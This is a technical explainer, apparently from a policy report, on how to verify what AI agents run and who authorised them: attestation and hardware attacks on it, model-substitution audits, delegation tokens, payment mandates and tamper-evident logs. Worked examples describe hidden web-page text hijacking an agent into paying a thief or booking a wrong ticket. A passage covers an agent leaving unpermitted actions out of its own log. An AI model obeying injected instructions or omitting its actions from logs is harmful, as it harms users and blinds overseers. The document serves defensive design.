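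A correctly attested agent can also be hijacked. Suppose the woman in Leeds asks for a hotel in Lisbon, and one hotel's page contains hidden text for visiting agents that gives a new account for deposits. The certified model treats the text as an instruction and outputs a £150 payment to a thief. The filter lets the payment through because it looks like an ordinary hotel deposit. The measurement still matches the approved value because the chip hashed the software when it loaded, and the web page arrived later as data. If the report also included a hash of the page, an investigator could later confirm what the agent had read, but the hash would not prevent the payment.

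*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting an agent's behaviour as well. Its system, AEGIS, checks whether the observed actions of agents on shared supercomputers stay within limits derived from the job someone authorised. A similar limit that allowed the travel agent to send deposits only to accounts the booking site has on file would have stopped this theft, but whoever writes such limits has to anticipate the fraud.

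The shop must also check that the attested program sent the order. If the company keeps a copy of the customer's login outside the TEE, another program can use it to place orders. The shop can prevent this by rejecting any order that arrives without an attestation report containing a hash of that order.

Attesting only the connection is riskier. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert an attested connection, so that a customer verifies a genuine server but sends data to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected products including Meta's system for processing WhatsApp data privately.

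### Attacks on the chips

All of these checks depend on the chip being sound. In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could break its protection cheaply. One such attack was Battering RAM (The Hacker News, 2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarised another that also worked on newer memory, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) added a third physical attack in September 2026.

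Three other attacks from 2026, all on AMD chips, needed only software: BadFuse (Shen and Qin, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*), Fabricked (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, *FABRICKED*) and Mior (XCA, *Mior*).

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Protection affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The server's motherboard | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with older DDR4 memory | Attacker can corrupt or replay protected data |
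| TEE.fail | The server's memory and operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Stolen Intel attestation key, forged reports |
| DDRop | One brief visit, plus control of the server's software | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Forged reports on Intel TDX |
| BadFuse | Control of the server's software and firmware | None | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan processors | Forged reports for any firmware version |
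| Fabricked and Mior | Control of the server's software | None | AMD SEV-SNP | Attacker can read and change protected data and forge reports |

Earlier work estimated that equipment like that used in TEE.fail cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts and extracted the attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. With that key they could sign reports for software running without any protection. They also passed off an Nvidia report from another computer as their own. An attacker with one compromised server could therefore make unapproved agents on many others appear approved until somebody noticed and the maker revoked the server's key.

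Intel confirmed in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, so it does not promise protection against them. AMD took the same view of a similar attack in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and planned no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

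The makers' position makes sense for a hospital that rents servers from a cloud company and trusts that company to guard them. It is much less useful to a regulator checking an operator who owns the server. A hostile operator can open the machine at any time, so its report is weak evidence of what it is running.

Attestation works better against an operator who rents a server, since a cloud company doesn't normally let customers open its machines or control the software that manages them. Chuang and colleagues recommend confirming that the chip is in a secure data centre, or accepting only specific chips known to be in one. The verifier then has to trust both the cloud company and the chip maker. This reduces the risk, but an attacker could still get access through maintenance staff or a government, as KU Leuven (2025) pointed out about Battering RAM.

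### Testing a model from outside

Many operators buy access to a model from a provider or reseller and have no attestation report to check. The seller can save money by quietly answering with a cheaper model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found deviations from the original model in a third of the services they audited for Meta's Llama models. Some of these deviations may have been unintentional. An operator can look for substitution by sending questions and analysing the answers.

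*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses simple multiple-choice questions to check which model a reseller is running. When asked for a random number, each model tends to pick certain numbers more often than others. If the genuine model answers "7" in 30 of 50 attempts and the reseller's model does so in 12 of 50, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The test uses five questions and 250 requests in total, at an estimated cost of between a third of a cent and five cents. It had a high detection rate across all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models, but it could also raise an alarm when a seller had only changed the settings of the right model.

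A seller who uses a different model for only some answers is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for such cases. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest sellers use different settings, which make all their answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the test first corrects for a shift in the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still unusually surprising.

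With 200 requests, costing under $0.16, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a seller replaced 10 per cent of answers, the test caught it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and type of request. In one of the other three, the test never detected an older version of Alibaba's Qwen answering ordinary requests when those answers came from the developer's own platform. It caught the same version 69 per cent of the time when the answers came from another company.

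A provider can also cheat by serving the right model at lower numerical precision, which is cheaper. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that an auditor's ability to detect this depended on both the questions asked and the model.

These tests are most useful to an honest operator who wants to check a supplier. They assess a batch of answers, so they cannot show which model produced one order for 40 bags. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes how a dishonest seller can evade them by sending recognisable test questions to the genuine model and customers' requests to a cheaper one. Using real customers' requests as test questions makes that harder, but the shop usually can't send questions to the travel company's model.

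*Model fingerprints* are identifying traits that an investigator can look for when someone may be running a copy of a model under another name. Developers can plant a fingerprint during training, such as an unusual answer to a secret question, or investigators can use patterns the model already has. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that someone running a model could use to hide its identity. The attacks completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes, and the models remained useful.

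Fingerprints can also identify the wrong model. *SELF* (2025) showed that specially chosen inputs could make an existing fingerprinting method find a close relationship between a version of Qwen and Llama 2, although the two were unrelated. A match may help an investigator decide where to look, but it is poor evidence on its own.

### Mathematical proofs of a model's computation

A cryptographic proof of computation shows that an output follows from a specific model and input. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) without necessarily revealing them. After each run, the provider produces a proof that the recipient can check without repeating the whole calculation. Unlike attestation, this does not require a trusted chip, so opening the server would not help a hostile operator forge a proof.

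The main obstacle has been speed. An early system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token, a token being a word or part of one. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that is 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens, compared with about 16 minutes at zkLLM's rate. A booking with 20 rounds of 1,000 tokens each would take five to eight minutes to prove, which is too slow to check each step of a live purchase but might be acceptable for a large bank transfer. Part of the improvement comes from newer hardware. Unlike zkLLM, *Sable* doesn't yet keep the model's parameters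 secret, but it cites another recent system, FlashProve, that does so at a similar speed.

Lighter methods save time by checking only part of the calculation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* needed about 6 milliseconds to commit to a run and 12 to verify a proof, but the proof was about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its method added less than 1 per cent to the running time of a 13-billion-parameter model. Partial checks may miss tampering. If each check had a 5 per cent chance of covering an altered part of the calculation, the recipient would need about 90 checks to be 99 per cent sure of catching the tampering.

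Even a complete proof covers only the model's calculation, and the operator still chooses the input. A hostile operator could reword the instructions until the certified model ordered 40 bags, then send the shop a valid proof of that run. If the woman's agent had read the thief's hotel page, the proof would confirm that the decision to pay him was the genuine model's output.

### Watermarks, files and actions

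*Provenance* is the origin and history of something, such as who or what made a file, or who carried out an action. Suppose an agent generates a photo of a holiday flat that doesn't exist, and someone posts it on a rental site to collect deposits. A mark in the photo may show which company's model made it. But the fraudster might have copied the photo from an innocent advertisement, so the mark doesn't show who posted it. The site's signed upload record might identify the account that posted the photo but not the model that made it, so an investigator needs evidence of both.

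A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that someone with the right key can detect. Text watermarks usually work by making a model slightly favour words selected by a secret key. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that editing can make such marks less reliable and that others can learn to imitate them. Text watermarks also don't carry over well to actions. In an example from *AgentMark* (2026), a model writes that Alice bookmarked a post with a travel tag, but the website receives only the commands to bookmark and tag, not the words that carried the watermark.

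AgentMark therefore puts the mark in the agent's choices. Suppose an agent often has two equally good next steps, such as checking the price or the delivery date first, and a secret key determines which it takes. An unrelated agent would have about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of matching 20 such choices by luck. If the investigator's record has only 10 of them, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000, so a shop that sees only a few requests may have too little to test. AgentMark aims to preserve the overall frequency of each choice so that the mark doesn't make the agent worse at its job.

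A behavioural watermark can help an honest company recognise its own agent's work, but a hostile operator can leave it out. It could also be used to frame someone. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that if the key depends on situations that recur, an observer can learn the agent's marked preferences from its logs and forge new actions in its name. In the paper's test, an attacker studied marked records and rewrote 50 unmarked ones to look as if they came from the owner's agent. A court given such a record would also need evidence that is harder to copy, such as a signed order or the bank's own record of the payment.

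## Showing on whose authority an agent acts

Evidence that a certified model ordered a plane ticket doesn't show that anyone asked for one. A payment service also needs to know whose money the agent may spend, on what, and how much. Suppose Alice lets her assistant spend up to €200 on travel. The assistant passes part of that authority, €150 for flights only, to a booking agent, which finds a fare and asks the payment service to pay the airline. A *delegation chain* is the linked record of who gave an agent its authority and to whom the agent passed part of it. The payment service never received Alice's request, so it has to use the chain to decide whether to pay.

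### Delegation, impersonation and an agent's own authority

The simplest arrangement is for Alice to give the booking agent her password so that it can log in as her. This is *impersonation*, which the IETF standard RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines as having all of another party's rights within some context and being "indistinguishable" from that party there. An agent could also impersonate Alice without her password or unlimited rights, for example by using a token that lets it appear as her for a single purchase.

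Under *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity, and its token carries both Alice's name and the agent's. An agent can also act on its *own authority*. For example, the booking company might pay airlines from its own account and bill Alice later. The payment service would then have no record that she was involved.

| | Impersonation | Delegation | Own authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the payment service sees | Alice | The booking agent, acting for Alice | The booking agent |
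| What it can record | Alice paid €140 | The booking agent paid €140 for Alice | The booking agent paid €140 |
| Whom it can refuse | Alice | This agent, or this agent when it acts for Alice | This agent |

If Alice disputes a payment that an impersonating agent made, the payment service's records show only that Alice paid. With delegation, they show which agent paid for her. The service can also refuse that agent or set it a lower limit while Alice keeps making her own payments. Amazon could not restrict Comet separately from its users in this way when Comet appeared in its store as an ordinary Chrome browser.

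A delegation token can also describe what the agent cannot do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text-only agent that logs in to a patient portal with a doctor's credentials. The agent receives all the records, including a specialist's video assessment, and suggests a diagnosis without having processed the video. If the token had stated that the agent could only process text, the portal could have requested that a person watch the video.

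Having an agent act on its own authority suits background work, such as checking fares overnight, but is risky when one agent serves many customers. Bob could ask the booking agent to cancel Alice's flight, and the airline would see a request from a company entitled to cancel it. Security engineers call such an agent a *confused deputy*, because someone without the necessary authority gets the agent to use its own. Under delegation, the agent would need a token from Alice to access or change her booking.

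A service can require agents to use delegated credentials only if it can keep them out of ordinary logins. Otherwise, a hostile operator who has a user's password can have the agent log in as that user.

### Alice's €200 under token exchange

RFC 8693 describes how to trade one token for another. The central party is an *authorization server*, a service that issues tokens and decides what each one permits. Alice's purchase could go like this:

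1. Alice signs in to the authorization server and approves the assistant. The server issues a token that lets the assistant spend up to €200 of her money on travel.
2. The assistant sends this token back to the server and asks for a new one for the booking agent, limited to flights and €150.
3. The server checks the old token and both agents' credentials. It also checks whether its policy allows the handover and whether the new limits fit inside the old ones. It then signs the new token.
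4. The booking agent presents the new token to the payment service and asks it to pay €140.
5. The payment service checks the server's signature, the expiry time, whether the token is meant for this service, and whether a €140 flight is within the limits.

The token in the last step might contain these entries:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | Alice |
| Current actor | Booking agent |
| Earlier actor | Assistant |
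| Limit | Flights, up to €150 |
| Valid at | The payment service |
| Expires | One minute after issue |

OAuth's ordinary "scope" entry is a list of words such as "profile" or "orders", which works badly for a limit in euros. A separate OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, provides structured fields for such details. The server must also compare the limits itself, because under RFC 8693 how narrow the new token must be depends on each server's policy.

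In the standard's example, the party that receives a token exchanges it. If the booking agent did so here, it would first hold the assistant's €200 token and could use it at any other service that accepted it. It is therefore safer for the assistant to get the narrower token itself and pass on only that.

The record of the chain has three weaknesses. Jones and colleagues specify that a service must base its decision on the token's main contents and the current actor, and that earlier actors are "informational only". A payment service that had stopped trusting Alice's assistant could see the assistant's name in the token but, under the standard, could not refuse the payment for that reason. Liu, Krishnan and Parecki (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that the list of actors also omits the limits that applied at each handover, and that the server writes the list without cryptographic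 confirmation from the agent that delegated. The payment service therefore relies on the server being right that Alice allowed €200 and that the assistant agreed to pass on €150.

An exchange also does not link the two tokens. If Alice withdraws the assistant's token, the booking agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the server has a separate way to pass on the withdrawal. An expiry time of one minute keeps that risk small, but the agents must then return to the server often. If the server is down, no agent can hand over authority to another.

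### Limits that can be tightened but not loosened

A *macaroon* is a token. Any holder can add restrictions to it, called caveats, but nobody can remove them. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) builds the token from a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. Each result serves as the key for hashing the next caveat.

In a toy version, the function adds the key to the spending limit, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits. The payment service's secret key is 57. For Alice's limit of 200, the service adds 57 to get 257 and squares that to get 66,049. The last three digits are 049, so it gives the assistant a macaroon with the limit and the tag 49. The assistant attaches a lower limit of its own, 150, using 49 as the key. The sum is 199, whose square is 39,601, so the new tag is 601. The assistant sends the booking agent both limits and the tag 601,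 but not the 49.

When the booking agent asks for €140, the payment service starts from 57, repeats both steps and also gets 601. If the booking agent had changed the 150 to 190, the service would get 121, and if it had deleted the 150, the service would get 49. Neither would match the 601. The booking agent could add a third limit of 500, but the payment would still have to satisfy every caveat. To loosen the limit, the agent would need the 49. It could find such a small number by trying all the possibilities, but not a real tag of, say, 128 bits.

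The assistant can therefore narrow Alice's authority without contacting the payment service or any other server. A caveat can also require the macaroon to come with proof from someone else, such as a fresh confirmation from a fraud-checking company or from a service that tracks withdrawn tokens.

The main drawback is that only someone with the secret key can check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can also create new ones. If the airline wanted to check Alice's limits itself, the payment service would have to give it the key, which would also let it issue spending authority. Biscuit, a successor to macaroons, uses public-key signatures, so anyone can verify a token with the issuer's public key.

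*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a similar design within OAuth. An issuer signs Alice's €200 token for the assistant. The assistant signs a narrower one, which contains the booking agent's public key and a hash of the €200 token. The booking agent then signs its payment request with its private key, so a thief who copied only the tokens could not spend the money. The hash prevents anyone from attaching the booking agent's token to a different authorisation, such as one for a business trip.

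| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Niyikiza's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues Alice's €200 token | Authorization server | Payment service | A trusted issuer |
| Who cuts the limit to €150 | The server, at the assistant's request | The assistant | The assistant |
| What the payment service checks | The server's signature and the last token's limits | The final tag and every caveat | Every signature, that no token is broader than the one before, and the last token's limits |
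| What it needs for the check | The server's public key, or a query to the server | Its own secret key | The issuer's public key |

Narrowing each token does not limit the total that several agents can spend. The assistant could give €150 to the booking agent and another €150 to a second agent that is looking for trains. Both tokens are narrower than Alice's, but together they allow €300. The booking agent could also use its token twice to buy two €140 tickets. Niyikiza acknowledges that the tokens don't restrict how many times an agent uses its authority. To enforce Alice's €200 limit, the payment service has to keep a running total for her original token, and if the agents use two payment services, they must share that total.

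An agent in the middle of the chain can also misuse its power to narrow the permissions it passes on. A hijacked assistant could limit the booking agent to flights from one overpriced website. This would pass every check because the new limit is stricter than the old one.

On the IETF's mailing list, Neil (2026) objected that the broader tokens higher up the chain remain valid, and asked what would stop an agent at the bottom from sending one back to an agent above it. Under the draft, whoever asks for a payment must sign with the key named in the last token, so the booking agent can't spend the assistant's €200 directly. This only partly answers the objection, because the assistant might accept a returned token as proof that the sender is entitled to make a request.

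### When the agents belong to different organisations

This is easiest inside one company, where one authorization server can serve everyone. Suppose instead that Alice's assistant comes from a phone maker, the booking agent from a travel company and the payment service from a bank. The bank then has to decide whether to trust the phone maker's statement that a person called Alice approved the purchase.

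*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) describes a way to cross such a boundary. The agent exchanges its token for a signed grant at its own organisation's server. It then presents the grant to the other organisation's server, which issues a token for use there. This works only if the second server already trusts the first. If 50 companies had to arrange this trust in pairs, they would need 1,225 agreements. A shared registry of trusted issuers would reduce the number, but someone would have to decide which issuers to admit.

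South and colleagues propose three linked tokens. The first identifies Alice and comes from the kind of service that already lets people sign in to other websites. The second, an agent token, describes the assistant. A delegation token, signed by Alice, refers to the other two and contains the limits and an expiry time. A third party could then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person and that this person granted the necessary permissions. Alice's signature means the bank doesn't have to rely entirely on the phone maker's account of what she approved. But the bank still has to trust the sign-in service, and the signature doesn't prove that Alice saw the terms she signed. A hostile operator that controlled her screen could display €20 and have her sign for €200.

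Organisations must also agree on what the limits mean. The phone maker may count airport parking as travel, while the bank's software may have no category for it. Niyikiza requires the checking service to refuse any request with a type of limit it doesn't recognise. This is safe, because ignoring the limit would silently widen the agent's authority, but legitimate purchases will fail until the companies use the same vocabulary.

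Making a chain prove more also makes it reveal more information to whoever reads it. Niyikiza notes that a chain that crosses organisations can expose the task, the agents involved and the limits on them. If the airline could read Alice's chain, it would learn that the booking agent may pay up to €150, and it might then price the seat at €149. The payment service should therefore see the limit, while the airline should receive only confirmation that the price is within it.

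Alice may not know that a second company is involved. Warner's draft law would require her specific consent before the assistant passed her authority to another company's agent, but a valid signature from the assistant doesn't show that she consented.

### Delegation standards in late 2026

No single format for these chains had become standard by the end of 2026. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Several appeared within a few months of each other and overlap considerably:

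- In April McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposed a consistent way to represent agents that act for people across organisations, which existing specifications lack.
- In July Liu and Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combined identity across organisations, evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several handovers.
- In August Asor (2026), in *Agent Delegation Chain*, proposed narrowing tokens built on OAuth's existing formats and named Niyikiza's draft as one with which it should converge.
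- Also in August Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, specified a chain that travels with each web request and whose every link the recipient must check.

The most advanced proposal is by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group adopted it, which means that the group agreed to work on the text, not that it approved a standard. By September the group's own version had replaced it. The July text mostly explains how to combine existing standards. Alice's name would go in one field of the token and the agent's in another, and the service receiving the token would have to consider both. The text also bars the model from having access to the agent's credentials, so that a hidden instruction on a web page can't make the model disclose them.

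A company can already build a delegation chain with token exchange, macaroons or Biscuit. But a legislature that required "a verifiable delegation chain" would have to either choose among unfinished formats or let each company use its own. If companies used a dozen different formats, a bank could not easily check their chains.

### Signed purchase mandates

Payment companies have a narrower problem because they only need to describe purchases, not everything an agent might do. They already have rules for disputes and a strong interest in reducing fraud. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses *mandates*, which are signed records of what a customer has authorised. A checkout mandate covers what the customer is buying, and a linked payment mandate covers the payment. Each has a matching receipt. The protocol specifies what each party must verify, and the mandates can serve as evidence in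 a dispute.

The protection depends on whether Alice is present when the agent buys. PayPal explains that under AP2, when she is present, the merchant signs the contents of the cart to guarantee that it will supply them, and she signs to approve them. Her signature then covers a particular flight at a particular price. When she is absent, she can only sign instructions beforehand, such as "a flight to Lisbon for under €150", and the agent chooses the flight. The mandate is then much closer to the spending limits in an ordinary delegation chain.

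By May 2026 Google had given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, according to the unofficial website agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026). Mastercard and Visa chair one of FIDO's two working groups on the subject. In September the alliance's head, Andrew Shikiar, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents' purchases need human authorisation and limits that others can verify cryptographically.

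The card industry has two other projects. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a payment see what the consumer authorised, information they do not routinely exchange today. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International began work on common standards for identifying and verifying agents that make purchases. Each company would keep its own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). A card network can therefore still refuse a purchase that looks suspicious, even if it comes from a recognised agent with a valid mandate.

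Such schemes may spread faster than general delegation standards because a few card networks can require them for payments. They would not cover an agent that deletes files or sends messages in Alice's name, since those actions involve no payment.

### A valid chain and the wrong ticket

Companies that sell identity systems often present a delegation chain as a way to settle who authorised an action. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), sent to NIST, calls such chains a "natural mechanism for non-repudiation", meaning that the responsible person or organisation cannot later deny the action. Taken further, the argument is that Alice authorised the purchase if every signature in the chain is valid.

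Suppose Alice wants to fly to Lisbon on 3 May. The booking agent reads a travel page containing hidden instructions from an outsider, and requests payment for a non-refundable €140 ticket for 3 June. The payment service confirms that Alice approved €200 for travel, that the assistant passed on €150 for flights, and that the booking agent signed the request with its own key. It also confirms that the ticket is for a flight and costs less than €150, so it pays.

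The chain proves that Alice granted this authority and that the purchase fell within it, but not that she wanted this ticket. The payment service can enforce the scope of her authority by comparing the amount, seller, type of purchase and time with set limits. It cannot check her intention, because it receives only a request from software, and the hijacked agent sends the same kind of request as a cooperative one. AP2 lists this among the problems that current payment systems leave open, namely how a merchant can be sure that an agent's request reflects "the user's true intent".

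The argument is more convincing when it is about who pays. A business that gives an employee a company card usually pays the bill when he books the wrong flight, and the airline doesn't have to investigate what his manager wanted. Sellers might refuse agents altogether if customers could cancel any purchase by saying the agent misunderstood. But Alice had no practical way to inspect the pages that the booking agent read, while the booking company could have tested its agent or insured its customers. The chain helps her by identifying the agent that made the mistake, but it should not be enough on its own to make her bear the loss.

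An agent that ignores her date leaves the same valid chain. So does a hostile booking company that picks 3 June because that seller pays it a €30 commission. In all these cases, a single payment still can't exceed €150, so the limits cap the loss, as they did for the payroll agent. SpruceID also makes this more modest argument.

Such attacks succeed often enough to matter. Bengio and colleagues report that, against models released up to July 2025, attackers succeeded about half the time within ten attempts, or about 7 per cent of the time per attempt if the attempts were independent. Newer models may do better, but an attacker who puts instructions on a public page gets a new attempt with every agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the travel page and 1 in 1,000 followed the instructions, ten customers would get the wrong ticket.

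### Binding permissions to a declared purpose

One response is to include more of the user's intention in the token's scope. If Alice's token had required a departure on 3 May, the payment service or the airline could have rejected the ticket for June. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another submission to NIST, proposes doing this systematically. A personhood credential would tie every agent to a person, and the agent would receive authority for one task at a time, depending on the purpose the person had declared.

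The system would set the booking agent's permissions from Alice's request before the agent read any web pages. Instructions on a page could still mislead the agent, but they could not change what the token allows. The proposal reports "near-perfect injection resistance on standardized benchmarks" and attributes it to injected instructions having no effect on what the agent is authorised to do, not to detecting them. The permissions would stop a purchase for the wrong date if Alice had declared the date. If she had asked for "a cheap flight in early May", a malicious page could still steer the agent to a bad flight on 6 May.

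Someone also has to translate Alice's request into limits a computer can check. South and colleagues conclude that natural language is not reliable enough to serve as a policy by itself, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. They suggest that a model draft formal rules from the user's words and that the user then review and correct them. For example, the model might turn "early May" into "1 to 10 May", and Alice could shorten the range. They leave it to future work to measure how reliably models translate such requests. Kasselman and colleagues likewise leave the translation of an agent's "mission" into permissions outside their specification.

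South and colleagues recommend starting with limits on *resources*, such as accounts, files and websites, because they are easy to list and ordinary software can enforce them. Limits on *tasks* are harder to enforce. Software can easily check that the booking agent uses only the airline's website and spends no more than €150, but "book a sensible flight" is hard to check. Each detail added to such a rule makes the system less useful, because if Alice has to specify the date, airport, airline, baggage and fare conditions, she has done much of the work she wanted the agent to do.

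### Asking before each act

Alice could instead approve each purchase when the agent is about to make it. She would then see the actual flight and would not have to anticipate every mistake. Kasselman and colleagues warn that a click on "yes" in the agent's own window is not enough, and require the click to lead to an authorisation from the server. Otherwise a hijacked agent or a hostile operator could report a click that never happened. The server could, for example, send a request to an app on Alice's phone. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for such requests doesn't fit well when an agent needs approval halfway through a task.

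South and colleagues point out that frequent requests cause *prompt fatigue*, in which people grant permission without a proper review. If Alice's agents sent her 20 requests a day and 1 in 500 was bad, she would receive a bad one about once every 25 days. After weeks of approving harmless requests, she would have little reason to read the next one carefully. SpruceID also objects that asking a person for a new OAuth authorisation at each interaction creates unnecessary overhead. SpruceID proposes giving agents short-lived permissions for specific purposes and asking a person only when an agent needs more.

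South and colleagues suggest a similar mix, with fixed rules for common actions and questions for rare or sensitive ones. The system then has to recognise which actions are sensitive. Asking Alice about payments over €100 would have caught the €140 ticket, but not a string of €90 mistakes. SpruceID notes that another agent could handle some approvals if a person had authorised it to. This saves people time, but an attacker might hijack the approving agent as well.

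What a request says may matter as much as how often it appears. SpruceID recommends that each request make sense without the conversation that led to it. "Allow payment of €140?" would not have helped Alice, since she expected to pay about that much. If the booking agent wrote the text, it might wrongly give the date as 3 May, because the page had misled it. The airline's signed cart in AP2 is a better source, because the airline knows which flight it is selling. Alice's phone could then show "Lisbon, 3 June, non-refundable", and she would have a fair chance of noticing the wrong month.

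## Activity logs and what they can establish

Suppose Alice approves the ticket for 3 June without noticing the month, and complains a week later. The booking company responds with a log of what its agent did. The log has *integrity* if nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them. It has *completeness* if no entries are missing, such as one for the agent's visit to the page with the hidden instructions. *Attribution* means that each entry correctly identifies who acted, which could be the booking agent, one of its sub-agents or an employee using the same account. *Meaning* is the reason for an action. The agent may have chosen June because of the hidden text, because the fare was lower or because it misread the date.

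Laws that require logs tend to treat these four properties as one, as the EU's rule on automatic recording does. Mathematical methods can strongly guarantee only integrity. The other three depend largely on who keeps the logs and whether anyone else recorded the same events.

### Chaining the entries

A *hash chain* makes changes to a log detectable, because the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. In a toy version, the log contains only payments. The software adds the previous hash to the amount, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the chain starts from 0 and an agent makes three payments:

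| Payment | Previous hash plus payment | New hash |
|---|---|---|
| £62 | 0 + 62 = 62 | 844 |
| £141 | 844 + 141 = 985 | 225 |
| £93 | 225 + 93 = 318 | 124 |

If somebody changes the £141 payment to £114, its hash becomes 764 and the last hash becomes 449. Deleting the payment changes the last hash to 969. Anyone who knows that the last hash should be 124 can therefore detect either change. Real logs use much longer hashes.

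The operator can defeat this check unless someone else holds a copy of the last hash. It can change the payment, replace 225 with 764 and 124 with 449, and present a chain that looks valid. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' permissions on a separate computer, acknowledges that someone with enough access can rewrite the whole chain.

If the booking company had sent 124 to Alice's bank on the day of the last payment, the bank could later prove that a log ending in 449 was not the original, even without seeing the payments. *aiAuthZ* suggests keeping the hash in storage that blocks later changes, or in a public log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also mentions timestamping services, which sign a hash together with the time, and ledgers that several organisations run jointly. All of these require trust in whoever holds the hash, so a service owned by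 the operator's parent company would be a poor choice.

If an operator sends its latest hash only at midnight, an intruder who breaks in at 9 a.m. has 15 hours to rewrite that day's entries. Sending the hash every minute would reduce this to a minute and take only 46 kilobytes a day, since each hash is 32 bytes long.

### Proving one entry among a million

A chain is inconvenient when a court needs to see only one payment, because the court must recompute every later hash to reach the end. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the *root*, remains.

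This example uses the three payments above and a fourth of £28. Squaring each amount and keeping the last three digits gives the hashes 844, 881, 649 and 784. To combine two hashes, the software doubles the left one, adds the right one, squares the sum and again keeps the last three digits. The first pair gives 761 and the second gives 724. Combining these two in the same way gives a root of 516.

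To prove the £93 payment is in the log, the operator reveals it along with two hashes, 784 and 761. The court hashes the payment to get 649, combines 649 with 784 to get 724, and combines 761 with 724 to get 516. If 516 matches the root the court already has from an independent source, the payment was in the log.

Each time the log doubles, the proof needs one more hash. A log of about a million (2^20) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof.

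The same paper takes Certificate Transparency as its model for recording agents' actions. Companies that issue website certificates enter them in public logs built as Merkle trees, and the major browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of an entry. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they did not request. The logs also provide *consistency proofs*, which show that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's.

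A dishonest log operator could show one tree to Alice and another to her bank. They would discover this by comparing roots, so it helps if many parties keep copies of the root. A travel company could publish the root of its log while keeping the entries about its customers' errands private.

### What a valid log can leave out

If the booking software never records the £141 payment, the chain goes from 844 to 969 and every check still succeeds. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a logging system that uses both chains and trees, and excludes completeness from its goals. The system protects the events that reach the recorder but does not ensure that all events reach it.

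Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no amount of signing can close this gap. Suppose an agent sends three emails, two with permission and one without, and leaves the unpermitted one out of its log. If it had sent only the two permitted emails, the log, its signatures and any hashes the operator had deposited elsewhere would be the same. No method that reads only those records can distinguish the two cases, so none can confirm that every email had permission.

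An experiment that Zhao cites found the same problem in practice. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. The log's hash chain flagged none of them, but a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

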